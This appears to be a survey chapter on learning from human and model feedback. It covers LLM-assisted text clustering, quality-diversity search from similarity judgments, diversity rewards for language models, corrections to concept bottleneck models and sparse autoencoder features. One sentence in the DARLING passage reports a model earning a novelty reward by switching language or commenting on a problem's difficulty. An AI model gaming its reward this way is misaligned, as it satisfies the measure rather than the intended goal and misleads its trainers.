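Since people can't answer 15,000 questions quickly, researchers have started asking language models whether items belong in the same cluster. Nie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints*, used 1,435 model calls to help group nine collections of short texts. They used 1,281 of the calls to build sets in which every text belongs to a different group. The model compared a new text with the members of a set, and the text joined only if it matched none of them. They used the other 154 calls to look for pairs that belong together. Such pairs are rare, making up only about 1% of all pairs in one test with 77 groups of five texts. To find them, the researchers chose texts near the centres of provisional groups and asked the model whether their nearest neighbours in an embedding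 belonged with them.

Measured against the collections' own labels, 88.9% of the resulting "same" pairs and 97.75% of the "different" pairs were correct. Nie and colleagues treated the answers as preferences. If a set of m linked texts ends up divided between groups, the penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{m - \text{number in the largest part}}{m - 1}$$

Suppose the language model wrongly links a refund request to nine complaints about delayed refunds. Leaving the request out of the complaints' group adds only one ninth of the maximum penalty, so the embedding can easily outweigh the mistake.

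Treating the answers as penalties rather than strict rules made a large difference to accuracy. On the eight collections where the strict-rule method produced results, average accuracy was 60.1% with penalties, 53.0% with strict rules and 54.5% with the embedding alone. Strict rules did worse than using no answers, although some of the strict-rule runs did not finish.

Asking about three texts at once can also save money. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Cost-Effective Text Clustering with Large Language Models*, point out that a question about three texts covers three pairs, so it gives twice as many pair answers per text read as a question about two. On a collection of tweets, their method reached 73.1% accuracy for about two US cents. Three-text questions should save people reading time too, though people may find them harder. Another way to save is to ask only about difficult items. *Adaptive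 Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) describes a method that uses the language model for records on the boundary between groups and gives the others the label of their neighbours.

The best order of questions also depends on where a model makes mistakes. When Gui and Shen had a small language model match citation records, its mistakes harmed the grouping less when they asked about the most similar pairs first than when they used a pivot. The model was wrong on 2.2% of the questions that joined records in this order, compared with 8.4% for the pivot. The advantage disappeared when they spread the same number of mistakes evenly over the pairs.

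### How fine the groups should be

All these error rates depend on which grouping is treated as correct. CLINC, one of the collections that Nie and colleagues used, appears in their tests both with 150 narrow intents and with 10 broad domains. If the intents are equal in size and each domain contains 15, then about 14 of every 15 pairs in the same domain have different intents. For those pairs, the correct answer to "do these belong together?" is no in the intent test and yes in the domain test. On its own, the embedding grouped the texts more accurately by intent (79%) than by domain (51%).

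A person who hasn't settled on a level of detail can also break the rule that if A belongs with B and B with C, then A belongs with C. An owner might say that mug paths at heights of 10 and 20 cm belong together, then 20 and 30, and so on up to 80. Each answer is reasonable, but the learner will infer from them that the lowest and highest paths belong together, and the owner would certainly say they don't.

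Taking a majority vote on each pair of items can cause the same trouble, even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose one person groups A with B, a second groups B with C, and a third puts all three together. A majority then says that A and B belong together, and that B and C do, but that A and C do not. No grouping fits all three of these answers. Collecting more votes won't fix this if people really want different groups.

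It therefore seems sensible to show people a few example groups at the intended level of detail first, and to record who gave each answer. A designer can also check the learner's inferences by asking people some questions whose answers it has already inferred. If people often contradict the inferences, the designer should stop relying on those inferences until it is clear whether the cause is a mistake, a shift in the level of detail or a disagreement between people.

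## Asking what counts as different

Sometimes people want several good solutions to choose from. An owner might like to see twenty ways of carrying the mug, and an illustrator using an image generator usually wants pictures that aren't near-copies of each other. A system can't just return its twenty best solutions, because the twenty best mug paths may differ only in the angle of the elbow. It needs a measure of difference that reflects what people care about.

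### Keeping the best solution of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for solutions that are both good and varied. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, stores solutions in a grid:

1. Someone chooses a few measures of difference, such as height and distance from the laptop, and divides their ranges into cells.
2. The algorithm makes new solutions by slightly changing ones it already has.
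3. It scores the quality of each new solution and works out which cell it belongs in.
4. The new solution goes into that cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. A path that scores 0.5 enters the grid if its cell is empty, while a path that scores 0.9 does not if its cell already holds one that scores 0.95. The usual measure of success is the QD score, which adds up the quality J of the best solution x in each of the s cells, with empty cells counting as zero:

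$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \max_{x \in C_i} J(x)$$

The results depend heavily on the measures chosen in step 1. If the grid records only height, a low path beside the laptop and a low path well clear of it fall in the same cell, and the algorithm discards one of them. Experts usually choose the measures by hand, which is easy when the measure is the position of a robot's hand but hard when the task is to compare pictures of a bear in a national park.

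### Learning the grid from similarity answers

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, replace the expert's choice with similarity questions. They start with random solutions and ask which of two is closer to a third. Their method, QDHF, uses the answers and the triplet loss to learn a linear projection that turns each solution's features into two numbers, which become the axes of the grid. When the search is 10%, 25% and 50% complete, they ask about solutions now in the grid, refit the projection and continue with the new axes. They repeat the questions because random solutions are mostly poor, and the differences among them may not describe the better solutions found later.

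The projection has to have few dimensions. With 50 divisions per axis, two dimensions give 2,500 cells, but the six dimensions of SIRL's embedding would give more than 15 billion.

Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on a flat robot arm with ten joints and on a robot in a maze. The true measure of difference was where the arm's hand, or the maze robot, ended up. A program simulated the human answers by comparing these positions, answering 1,000 questions for the arm and 200 for the maze. The table gives QD scores and includes the best of four versions of an unsupervised method, which learns its measures by compressing the data without any answers.

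| Source of the measures | Arm, all solutions | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unsupervised version | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Answers about random solutions only | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF, with repeated questions | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True measure | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The "all solutions" columns count every solution the search found, sorted afterwards by the true measure. The final archive contains only those kept in the learned grid. On the arm, QDHF nearly matches the true measure when all solutions are counted, but many of them are left out of its final archive. Anyone using the results receives the archive, so 56.4 is the more relevant figure. In the maze, the QD score of QDHF's archive was no better than the baselines', although it filled slightly more cells (27.2%, against 24.4% for the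 next best).

On the arm, spreading the questions over the search raised the archive score from 31.8 to 56.4, though both versions used 1,000 answers.

These tests were also easier because a linear projection of the inputs could reproduce the true measure exactly. The arm's features were the sines and cosines of its accumulated joint angles, and the hand's position is a weighted sum of those. The maze features included the robot's position at every moment, including the last. The unsupervised method had the same inputs, so they don't explain QDHF's lead. But a designer with a less familiar problem may not know which features to supply.

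When the researchers reversed 5% of the arm answers at random, the scores hardly changed. With 20% reversed, the archive score fell to 35.4, still above the 31.8 reached with perfect answers about random solutions. People's mistakes may be less random, though. If people consistently judged the arm by its elbow, QDHF would presumably learn a grid of elbow positions.

### More varied pictures

Ding and colleagues also applied QDHF to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where no true measure of difference exists. They used CLIP to score quality by how well each picture matched the prompt. Instead of asking people, they used 10,000 answers from DreamSim, the similarity measure trained on people's answers about images. For comparison, they generated 2,000 random pictures per prompt and kept the 400 that matched it best.

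The average DreamSim distance between pictures was 0.52 for QDHF and 0.41 for the comparison sets. This is weak evidence because both the feedback and the scores came from DreamSim. If DreamSim's distances don't match the differences people see, QDHF could learn the error and still score well.

As an independent check, 50 people compared two sets of 16 pictures for each of 100 prompts, without knowing which method had produced them. They found QDHF's set more diverse in 66.7% of judgments and the other set in 24.8%, and they preferred QDHF's set in 58.4% and the other in 31.9%. In the remaining cases they couldn't decide.

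So people did see the extra variety, and they usually liked it. But QDHF's pictures came from all over its grid, while the comparison pictures were chosen only for how well they matched the prompt. Ding and colleagues did not show people pictures from a grid with unsupervised measures, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the similarity answers.

People also didn't always prefer the more varied set. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found QDHF's pictures more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set. Some said they liked pictures that concentrated on the subject. Variety improved accuracy when the prompt named two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock". Stable Diffusion often gives both objects the same colour, and a varied set is more likely to include a picture with the right colours. People judged QDHF's set more accurate in 52.8% of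 cases and the other set in 40.6%.

### Asking for the most different pair

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes DivHF, a similar method developed at the same time as QDHF. The person sees three behaviours and picks the most similar pair and the most different pair. This ranks all three pairs, so there are six possible answers, and each answer can convey up to 2.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a QDHF question. DivHF uses only part of that information, because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two chosen pairs, with similarity in place of reward, and leaves out the pair ranked between them.

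The researchers tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots. Two gaits counted as different if the feet spent different fractions of the time on the ground, since a robot with many gaits that differ in this way can recover from damage to a leg. A program again gave the answers, this time for 25,000 triples. A person taking ten seconds per triple would need about 69 hours, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of questions is a limitation.

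| Robot | Correct rankings, QDHF's loss | Correct rankings, DivHF | QD score relative to true measure, QDHF's loss | QD score relative to true measure, DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36% | 56% | 31% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 56% | 66% | 53% | 50% |
| Ant | 61% | 72% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 31% | 31% | 29% | 48% |

Guessing would rank all three pairs correctly 17% of the time. DivHF learned something about the gaits, but its searches reached at most half the score of a search that used the true measure. Its loss did better than QDHF's on three of the four robots. The comparison changed only the loss function and left out QDHF's repeated questions, which had helped a lot on the arm, so it doesn't show which complete method is better.

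A more accurate measure did not always produce a better search either. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF ranked the pairs correctly only 35% of the time, yet its QD score was 60% higher than the full version's. Ding and colleagues had found that accuracy on held-out answers closely tracked the QD score on the arm, and they suggested using it to judge whether a designer has collected enough feedback, but the HalfCheetah result is a reason for caution. Perhaps a measure can be accurate on the gaits people judged but unreliable on the new ones that the search produces. If so, asking more questions during the search might help.

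### Pairs of answers from language models

Language models have a similar problem, because they often repeat nearly the same answer. Recent work that teaches them human notions of difference mostly asks people about pairs of texts. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two texts as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs themselves and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with their labels on 79% of the rest.

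The classifier then sorts a sample of texts into groups by answering same-cluster questions, and the number of groups is the number of distinct answers. By this count, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers in ten attempts. If the classifier had an independent 10% chance of wrongly matching each pair of different texts, a new text that belonged in none of five existing groups would have a 41% chance of being placed in one of them.

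In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same labels to compute a training reward. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3, while the remaining two jokes keep their full scores.

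Training an 8-billion-parameter model for quality alone reduced its distinct answers from 5.3 in ten to 2.1. Training with DARLING gave 5.5, and the model also scored higher for quality. But NoveltyBench supplied both the labels behind the reward and the diversity test, as DreamSim had done for the pictures. Here, no independent raters were asked whether the answers were more varied.

The mathematics experiments provide a better check, although a language model supplied their labels. With DARLING, the share of competition problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts was 8 to 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. When the researchers rewarded unusual sequences of words instead of differences in meaning, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was.

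People need some expertise to give these labels. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators with engineering-related degrees judged whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem used the same approach, and agreed on 80% of 80 pairs. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) left out its mathematics labels because several annotators couldn't follow the solutions.

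### From pairs to whole sets

Even perfect answers about pairs don't determine which of two sets is more varied. Suppose two sets each contain four pictures that differ only in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Set A has brightness values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and set B has 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The average distance between pictures is 0.67 in A and 0.56 in B, so A is more diverse by this measure, even though it contains only two distinct pictures, each shown twice.

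The Vendi score avoids this by estimating the effective number of distinct items. It takes the table of similarities between all K items, divides it by K, and computes

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k\Big)$$

where the λₖ are the table's eigenvalues, which show how the variation divides among independent directions. V is 1 if all the items are identical and K if they have nothing in common. If similarity is 1 minus the difference in brightness, A scores 2 and B about 2.7.

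Checking whether such a formula matches human judgment requires asking people about sets. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed people two sets of pictures and asked which was more diverse. The researchers had built the sets so that they knew how much one attribute, such as the type of chair, varied in each. With sets of four, people gave the expected answer only 30% of the time when the question didn't name the attribute, and 82.5% when it did. With sets of eight, they gave the expected answer 53.3% of the time when the question named the attribute, and 77.9% when they were first asked to count the different values in each set.

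People may be able to judge variety despite the 30%. Someone who doesn't know that the question is about chair types may reasonably choose the set with more varied backgrounds. The expected answers could also be wrong. In one set that should have contained eight types of chair, everyone counted three or four, because chairs described as metal, iron and aluminium looked much the same.

When the attribute was named and the counting step was included, raters agreed closely and took 32 seconds per comparison on average. The Vendi score matched people's choice of set about 65% of the time, and about 80% when people's counts differed by more than four. It can therefore detect large differences in variety but is much less reliable for small ones.

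For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million answers in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures by a stated aspect, such as lighting or pose. They used these answers to train TPIPS, a model that can measure similarity in whatever aspect a user types. It doesn't separate aspects perfectly. When the aspect is the number of objects, it rates a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pictures of two ducks than to pictures of two of anything else.

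*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) uses TPIPS to produce sets of images that vary in the way a user requests. One participant wanted different dog breeds, and another asked for "crazy endings that would surprise them" in a comic. A language model writes several versions of the prompt. Its training reward is a diversity score, the Vendi score computed from TPIPS similarities, minus penalties for problems such as departing from the prompt. Without the penalties, the diversity score nearly doubled, but the images stopped following the prompt.

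T-DIG thus learns from human answers about triplets, and people judge whole sets only at the end. This final check matters because TPIPS is both the model's training reward and the measure used to score its results. Separate raters compared sets of four pictures and found T-DIG's more varied in the requested way in 64% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the image generator and the competing method. Part of the gain came from telling the language model what to vary. Average variety ratings out of 10 were 2.4 to 3.9 for ordinary repeated sampling, 5.6 to 6.9 when the language model was told what to vary but had no diversity training, and 7.4 to 8.3 after training.

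Some researchers have people rate sets for diversity, then have a model do the rating. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), three linguistically trained annotators rated 60 four-sentence sets from 1 to 5 and ranked those that shared an input. The eight pairs of sets on which they agreed most became examples in a prompt that asks GPT-4o to judge diversity. These examples give the model clear cases to imitate, but they leave out the cases where people disagree about what counts as different.

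## Correcting the concepts a model reports

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from named concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models from an encoder, which turns an input such as a photograph of a bird into a list of concept values, and a simple predictor, which turns those values into an answer. A person can therefore make a concept correction, overwriting a concept value to change the answer directly.

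Suppose a model has to recognise Savannah sparrows from a single concept, "striped chest", with a value c between 0 and 1. Its predictor has a bias of −0.5 and gives the concept a weight of 2:

$$P(\text{Savannah}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2c - 0.5)}}$$

If the encoder misses the stripes, c is 0, the probability is 0.38, and the model chooses another species. A person who sees the stripes changes c to 1, which raises the probability to 0.82 and corrects the answer. They don't need to know which sparrows have striped chests. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) notes that most people can report a bird's wing colour even if they can't name the species. On a chest X-ray, a layperson can recognise a support device, but recognising other findings takes the training of a nurse, a doctor or a radiologist.

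Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the values that an already trained encoder predicts. In joint training, the two parts learn together, so the encoder can adjust its concept values to improve the final answer. They tested all three on photographs of 200 bird species described by 112 yes-or-no concepts. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, the other two about 24%, and an ordinary network without a bottleneck 17.5%. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The bird models predicted about 97% of concept values correctly, which leaves three or four mistakes per photograph for someone to correct.

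### How much a correction can repair

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested corrections on pictures of fictional robots. They had set the rule linking a robot's body parts to its type, so they could give a model exactly the right concepts. Without corrections, this model classified 84.5% of robots correctly, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. When a simulated person with perfect knowledge corrected at most one uncertain concept per robot, the model's accuracy rose to 91.8%. Correcting all the uncertain concepts raised it only to 92.0%.

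More corrections can lower accuracy if the person makes mistakes. With a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, accuracy was 88.6% after at most one correction but 86.0% after correcting every concept. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time was much less useful, because it could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A person's average accuracy can therefore be misleading, because they need to be accurate on the concepts that the model being corrected gets wrong.

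A person can correct only the concepts on the list. In another test, the list included six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had other types. A person might see that a robot's feet were pointed, for example, but have no way to tell the model. Even with every listed concept correct, the model classified only 77% of the robots with unlisted foot types correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

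### Emails and sparrows

Simulated people always make the corrections that researchers ask for, but real people may not. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The task was fairly familiar, but concepts such as "operational tone" and "time pressure" leave room for opinion. In the second, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Few people know these birds well, but a striped chest or a white throat is easy to see.

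Each participant classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight. Four groups received different levels of support. The first had no help, the second saw the model's answer, and the third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The fourth could switch those concepts on or off and see whether the answer changed. Nobody learned whether their classifications were right.

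| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts as well as the answer improved accuracy over no support in both experiments, while the answer alone helped significantly only with emails. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another overall. Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of letting people make corrections, because those groups differed only in whether they could make them, and their results were almost the same.

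The comparison with no support is less reliable for the birds. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and a disproportionate number came from the group without support. They assigned some later participants to particular groups to even out the numbers, but the results were the same when they analysed only the first 400 recruits.

People changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. In the email experiment, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. But most wrong values went uncorrected, and about a third of the people who could make corrections never made any (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds).

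With birds, participants were right in 88% of the trials in which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which was not a significant difference. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never made a correction, accuracy in the fourth bird group rose to 86%, significantly higher than among people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.049). The same exclusion made no significant difference to this comparison for emails.

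However, leaving those people out undoes the random assignment. Participants who chose to make corrections may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement with emails. This argument is only partly convincing, because extra effort might help more when the useful details are visible in a photograph.

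A further analysis gives somewhat better evidence. Among people who classified birds and made at least one correction, accuracy was higher on trials with a correction than on trials without one, after adjusting for differences between people and between photographs. So the difference doesn't come only from comparing people who made corrections with people who made none. But someone who clearly sees a bird's chest may be more likely both to correct the model and to classify the bird correctly anyway. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly choose the trials on which each person is allowed to make corrections.

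Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help most when the task is hard and the concepts are clear. Two members of the team labelled the concepts by hand, and before discussion they agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels. The email dataset's concept labels came from language models, so some of the values that were counted as correct, and that participants changed, may have been wrong.

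The two experiments also differed in how much correct concept values could improve the model's accuracy. When the researchers gave the bird model the correct values, it classified every test photograph correctly, compared with 81.4% using its own values. For the email model, the dataset's concept labels raised accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%, so even perfect corrections would have improved its answers very little. A designer can check this before recruiting anyone by giving the predictor the true concept values and measuring how much its accuracy improves.

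Letting people correct a model's concepts may also affect how they respond to visible mistakes. In an exploratory analysis of the bird experiment, people who could only look at the concepts tended to reject more of the model's right answers when more of the concepts were wrong, but people who could correct the concepts did not show this tendency. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), but it suggests that showing people concepts they can't correct could sometimes make them trust the model too little.

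### Feedback that changes the model

A correction fixes one answer but doesn't change the model, so if the encoder misses the stripes on the next sparrow, someone has to correct it again. Some faults can't be expressed as corrections. Suppose a model has learned that birds photographed on beaches are usually waterbirds. When it reports "beach" for a picture that shows a beach, the concept value is right, but the model is wrong to use it as evidence about the bird.

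Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, let people give feedback on the concept itself. Their method, CBDebug, works as follows:

1. A person looks through the model's concepts and marks those that shouldn't count, such as "beach" and "forest".
2. The method removes the marked concepts from the model.
3. It uses the old encoder to score every training picture for each removed concept.
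4. It gives more weight to pictures that go against the unwanted pattern, such as a waterbird in a forest.
5. It alters some of the pictures that fit the pattern, for example by blending bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water, and keeps their labels.
6. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures.

In step 4, the method shuffles the labels among the pictures, which breaks any link between backgrounds and birds. It then estimates how much more or less common each combination of bird and background is after shuffling. Suppose half the pictures show waterbirds, and 95% of each kind of bird appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the original pictures but 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water fall from 47.5% to 25% and get a weight of about 0.53. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the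 bird.

Six people marked concepts in two kinds of model, each trained on two image collections with known misleading patterns. The concepts are image patches in PIP-Net and words or phrases in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and background on which the model is least accurate.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc model, Waterbirds | Post-hoc model, MetaShift |
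|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone made the post-hoc model worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this model, which had only about 10 to 30 concepts, had relied so heavily on the background that it neglected useful features of the birds. After people removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", ordinary retraining led the model to use "water" and "bamboo" instead. CBDebug replaced the background concepts with features such as "duck-like body".

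The size of the improvement is uncertain. For the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, the standard deviation between sessions was 16 percentage points, and changing the weights without altering any pictures did slightly better than the full method. When a language model rather than people marked the concepts, worst-group accuracy on a set of face photographs rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

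Marking one concept can change the weight of every training picture, so this feedback, including any mistakes in it, has far more influence than a single correction. In the robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues tried a rule that a designer might plausibly impose, and it made the model ignore knees. The model could not detect knees reliably, so ignoring them improved its accuracy at first. But knees did matter, and the model could no longer benefit when someone corrected that concept. With the rule, correcting every concept raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight without it, and the final accuracy was lower.

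### Wrong concept labels

Before anyone can correct a concept bottleneck model, someone usually has to label the concepts in its training data. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of mistakes in these labels by randomly reversing some of them in the bird dataset.

| Concept labels reversed | Concept values predicted correctly | Species predicted correctly | Species predicted correctly after correcting every concept |
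|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the labels reversed, the model still predicted 85.4% of concept values correctly, but that left about 16 mistakes among 112 concepts, enough to make the species predictions almost useless. Correcting every concept didn't fully repair the model, because the wrong labels had also distorted the predictor's weights. "Grey back", for example, had been one of the most important concepts for recognising Le Conte's sparrow but ended up with very little weight.

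When Park and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels, accuracy fell to 66% on about 23% of the concepts and stayed at 99% on the others. The researchers suggest that rare concepts may become harder to learn. For example, if a trait appears in 5% of photographs and 20% of its labels are reversed, 4% of all photographs have a correct "present" label and 19% have a wrong one, so only about one "present" label in six is right.

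Park and colleagues recommend correcting the concepts the model is least certain about, since these are often the damaged ones. They also tried a training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of the labels reversed, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% reversed.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that treats the recorded label as better than a value drawn from the model's own predictions, but not necessarily correct. The model learns only when the two differ. If it gives the recorded label a probability of one half, they differ half the time, so the average adjustment is half as large as in ordinary training. A wrong label therefore does less damage. The method outperformed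 ordinary training on three datasets, with or without mistakes added to the labels.

Real labelling mistakes are often less random than these. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows that way. This removes many individual mistakes, but Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped chest". Penaloza and colleagues note that random cropping during training can also hide a trait. The problem affects a lot of research, since 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed used this bird dataset.

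Labels for hidden traits also make it unclear what a person should report. Suppose the model reports "striped chest" for a Savannah sparrow seen from behind. Someone who can't see any stripes might honestly switch the concept off, which in the invented example would lower the probability of the right species from 0.82 to 0.38. The instructions should specify whether a concept describes the photograph or the species, and the interface should offer a "not visible" option. Bogani and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing photographs in which all six traits were visible and checking the labels by hand, so corrections may work less well on ordinary photographs.

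### Concept values that carry extra information

When a bird's chest is hidden, an encoder can predict its stripes only from other clues, such as the bird's back or surroundings. The value for "striped chest" may then contain information about the species that has nothing to do with stripes, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model classifies people as male or female and its value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

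Leakage is possible because concept values are usually numbers between 0 and 1, while a person may see only "present" or "absent". In the sparrow example, values of 0.1 and 0.4 would both appear as "absent", but they give probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. That difference could carry information about the background to the predictor. Joint training encourages this because the encoder can improve the final answer by adjusting its concept values. In independent training, the predictor learns only from true concept values, so it can't learn to use such signals.

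*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of leakage, in which a concept value contains extra information about either the final answer or other concepts. One way to detect the first kind is to train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concept values and another to predict it from the predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values must contain information beyond the concepts.

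Leakage can make correct feedback harmful. When Skirzyński and colleagues used concepts that a language model had written, the basic model classified 72.7% of robots correctly before any corrections and 64.1% after perfect ones. They then rounded each of the model's concept values to 0 or 1, which left its yes-or-no answers unchanged, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the model had relied on information in the exact values, which any correction erases. Part of the loss might also come from giving the predictor zeros and ones, which it had not seen in training. Either way, rounding the values is a simple test to run before asking people for corrections.

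Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are rarely complete, although most researchers in this field treat leakage as a fault to eliminate. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its concept list omits "scales". If it can use only the listed concepts, it will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it.

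The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the listed concepts leave out, and the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the representation that a correction replaces. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong answers when every listed concept has its true value. The predictor then has to learn to use corrected concepts together with the extra information.

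In the main experiment, the bird models had only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two detected the 22 concepts almost equally well, and corrections improved both. They also used the concepts similarly. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts in both models, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0, and corrections barely improved accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga thus accepts that leakage can make corrections ineffective, but shows that corrections can still work in a model with leakage.

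This is a strong answer to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but a less convincing answer to the worry about explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, they can't fully explain a model's predictions even if there is no leakage. The 22 concepts don't cover everything that makes a bird a Savannah sparrow, but the answer of a model without leakage follows entirely from their values, which a person can check. If the model also uses 500 unnamed values, someone could confirm all 22 concepts and still not know whether the prediction depended on the background. The paper sets such shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks, but finding them is one of the main reasons to show people a model's concepts.

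A leaky model trained in this way seems the better choice if people mainly want accurate answers that they can sometimes improve. If they have to verify the grounds for each answer, it would be safer to prevent leakage and work on adding the missing concepts.

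## Reviewing the features inside a trained language model

The designer of a concept bottleneck model gives it a list of named concepts, so people know what they can correct. An ordinary language model has no such list. Its internal activity at each word is a long row of numbers, and few of those numbers mean anything to a reader. A sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, produces a list afterwards by rewriting the activity in terms of units called latents. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

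$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here x is the model's activity. Each latent i has a fixed direction vᵢ and an activation fᵢ(x), which is usually zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the remaining error. Suppose the activity is just two numbers, (2, 1.1), and b is zero. One latent has direction (1, 0) and stands for female-associated words, and another has direction (0, 1) and stands for nursing. If their activations are 2 and 1, their contributions add up to (2, 1), leaving an error of (0, 0.1).

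Training reduces the error and penalizes total activation so that few latents are active at once. Nobody specifies which concepts the network should find. Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a small language model, and gave each autoencoder 64 times as many latents as there were numbers in the activity. Across the layer outputs, the average number of latents active at a time ranged from 54 to 108. The error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activity, which someone reviewing only latents does not see.

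### What the reviewer sees

A latent is initially identified only by a number. To help people interpret it, Marks and colleagues display the words that activate it most strongly and the words whose probability changes most when they switch it off. Below these, they show passages of text with the activating words highlighted, darker for stronger activation. For example, one latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to nursing terms such as "RN".

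The reviewer can describe what the latent stands for, or report that it seems to mix several concepts. They can also judge whether it should matter for a given task. For example, a model shouldn't rely on female-associated words to tell nurses from professors, but it needs them to choose between "he" and "she".

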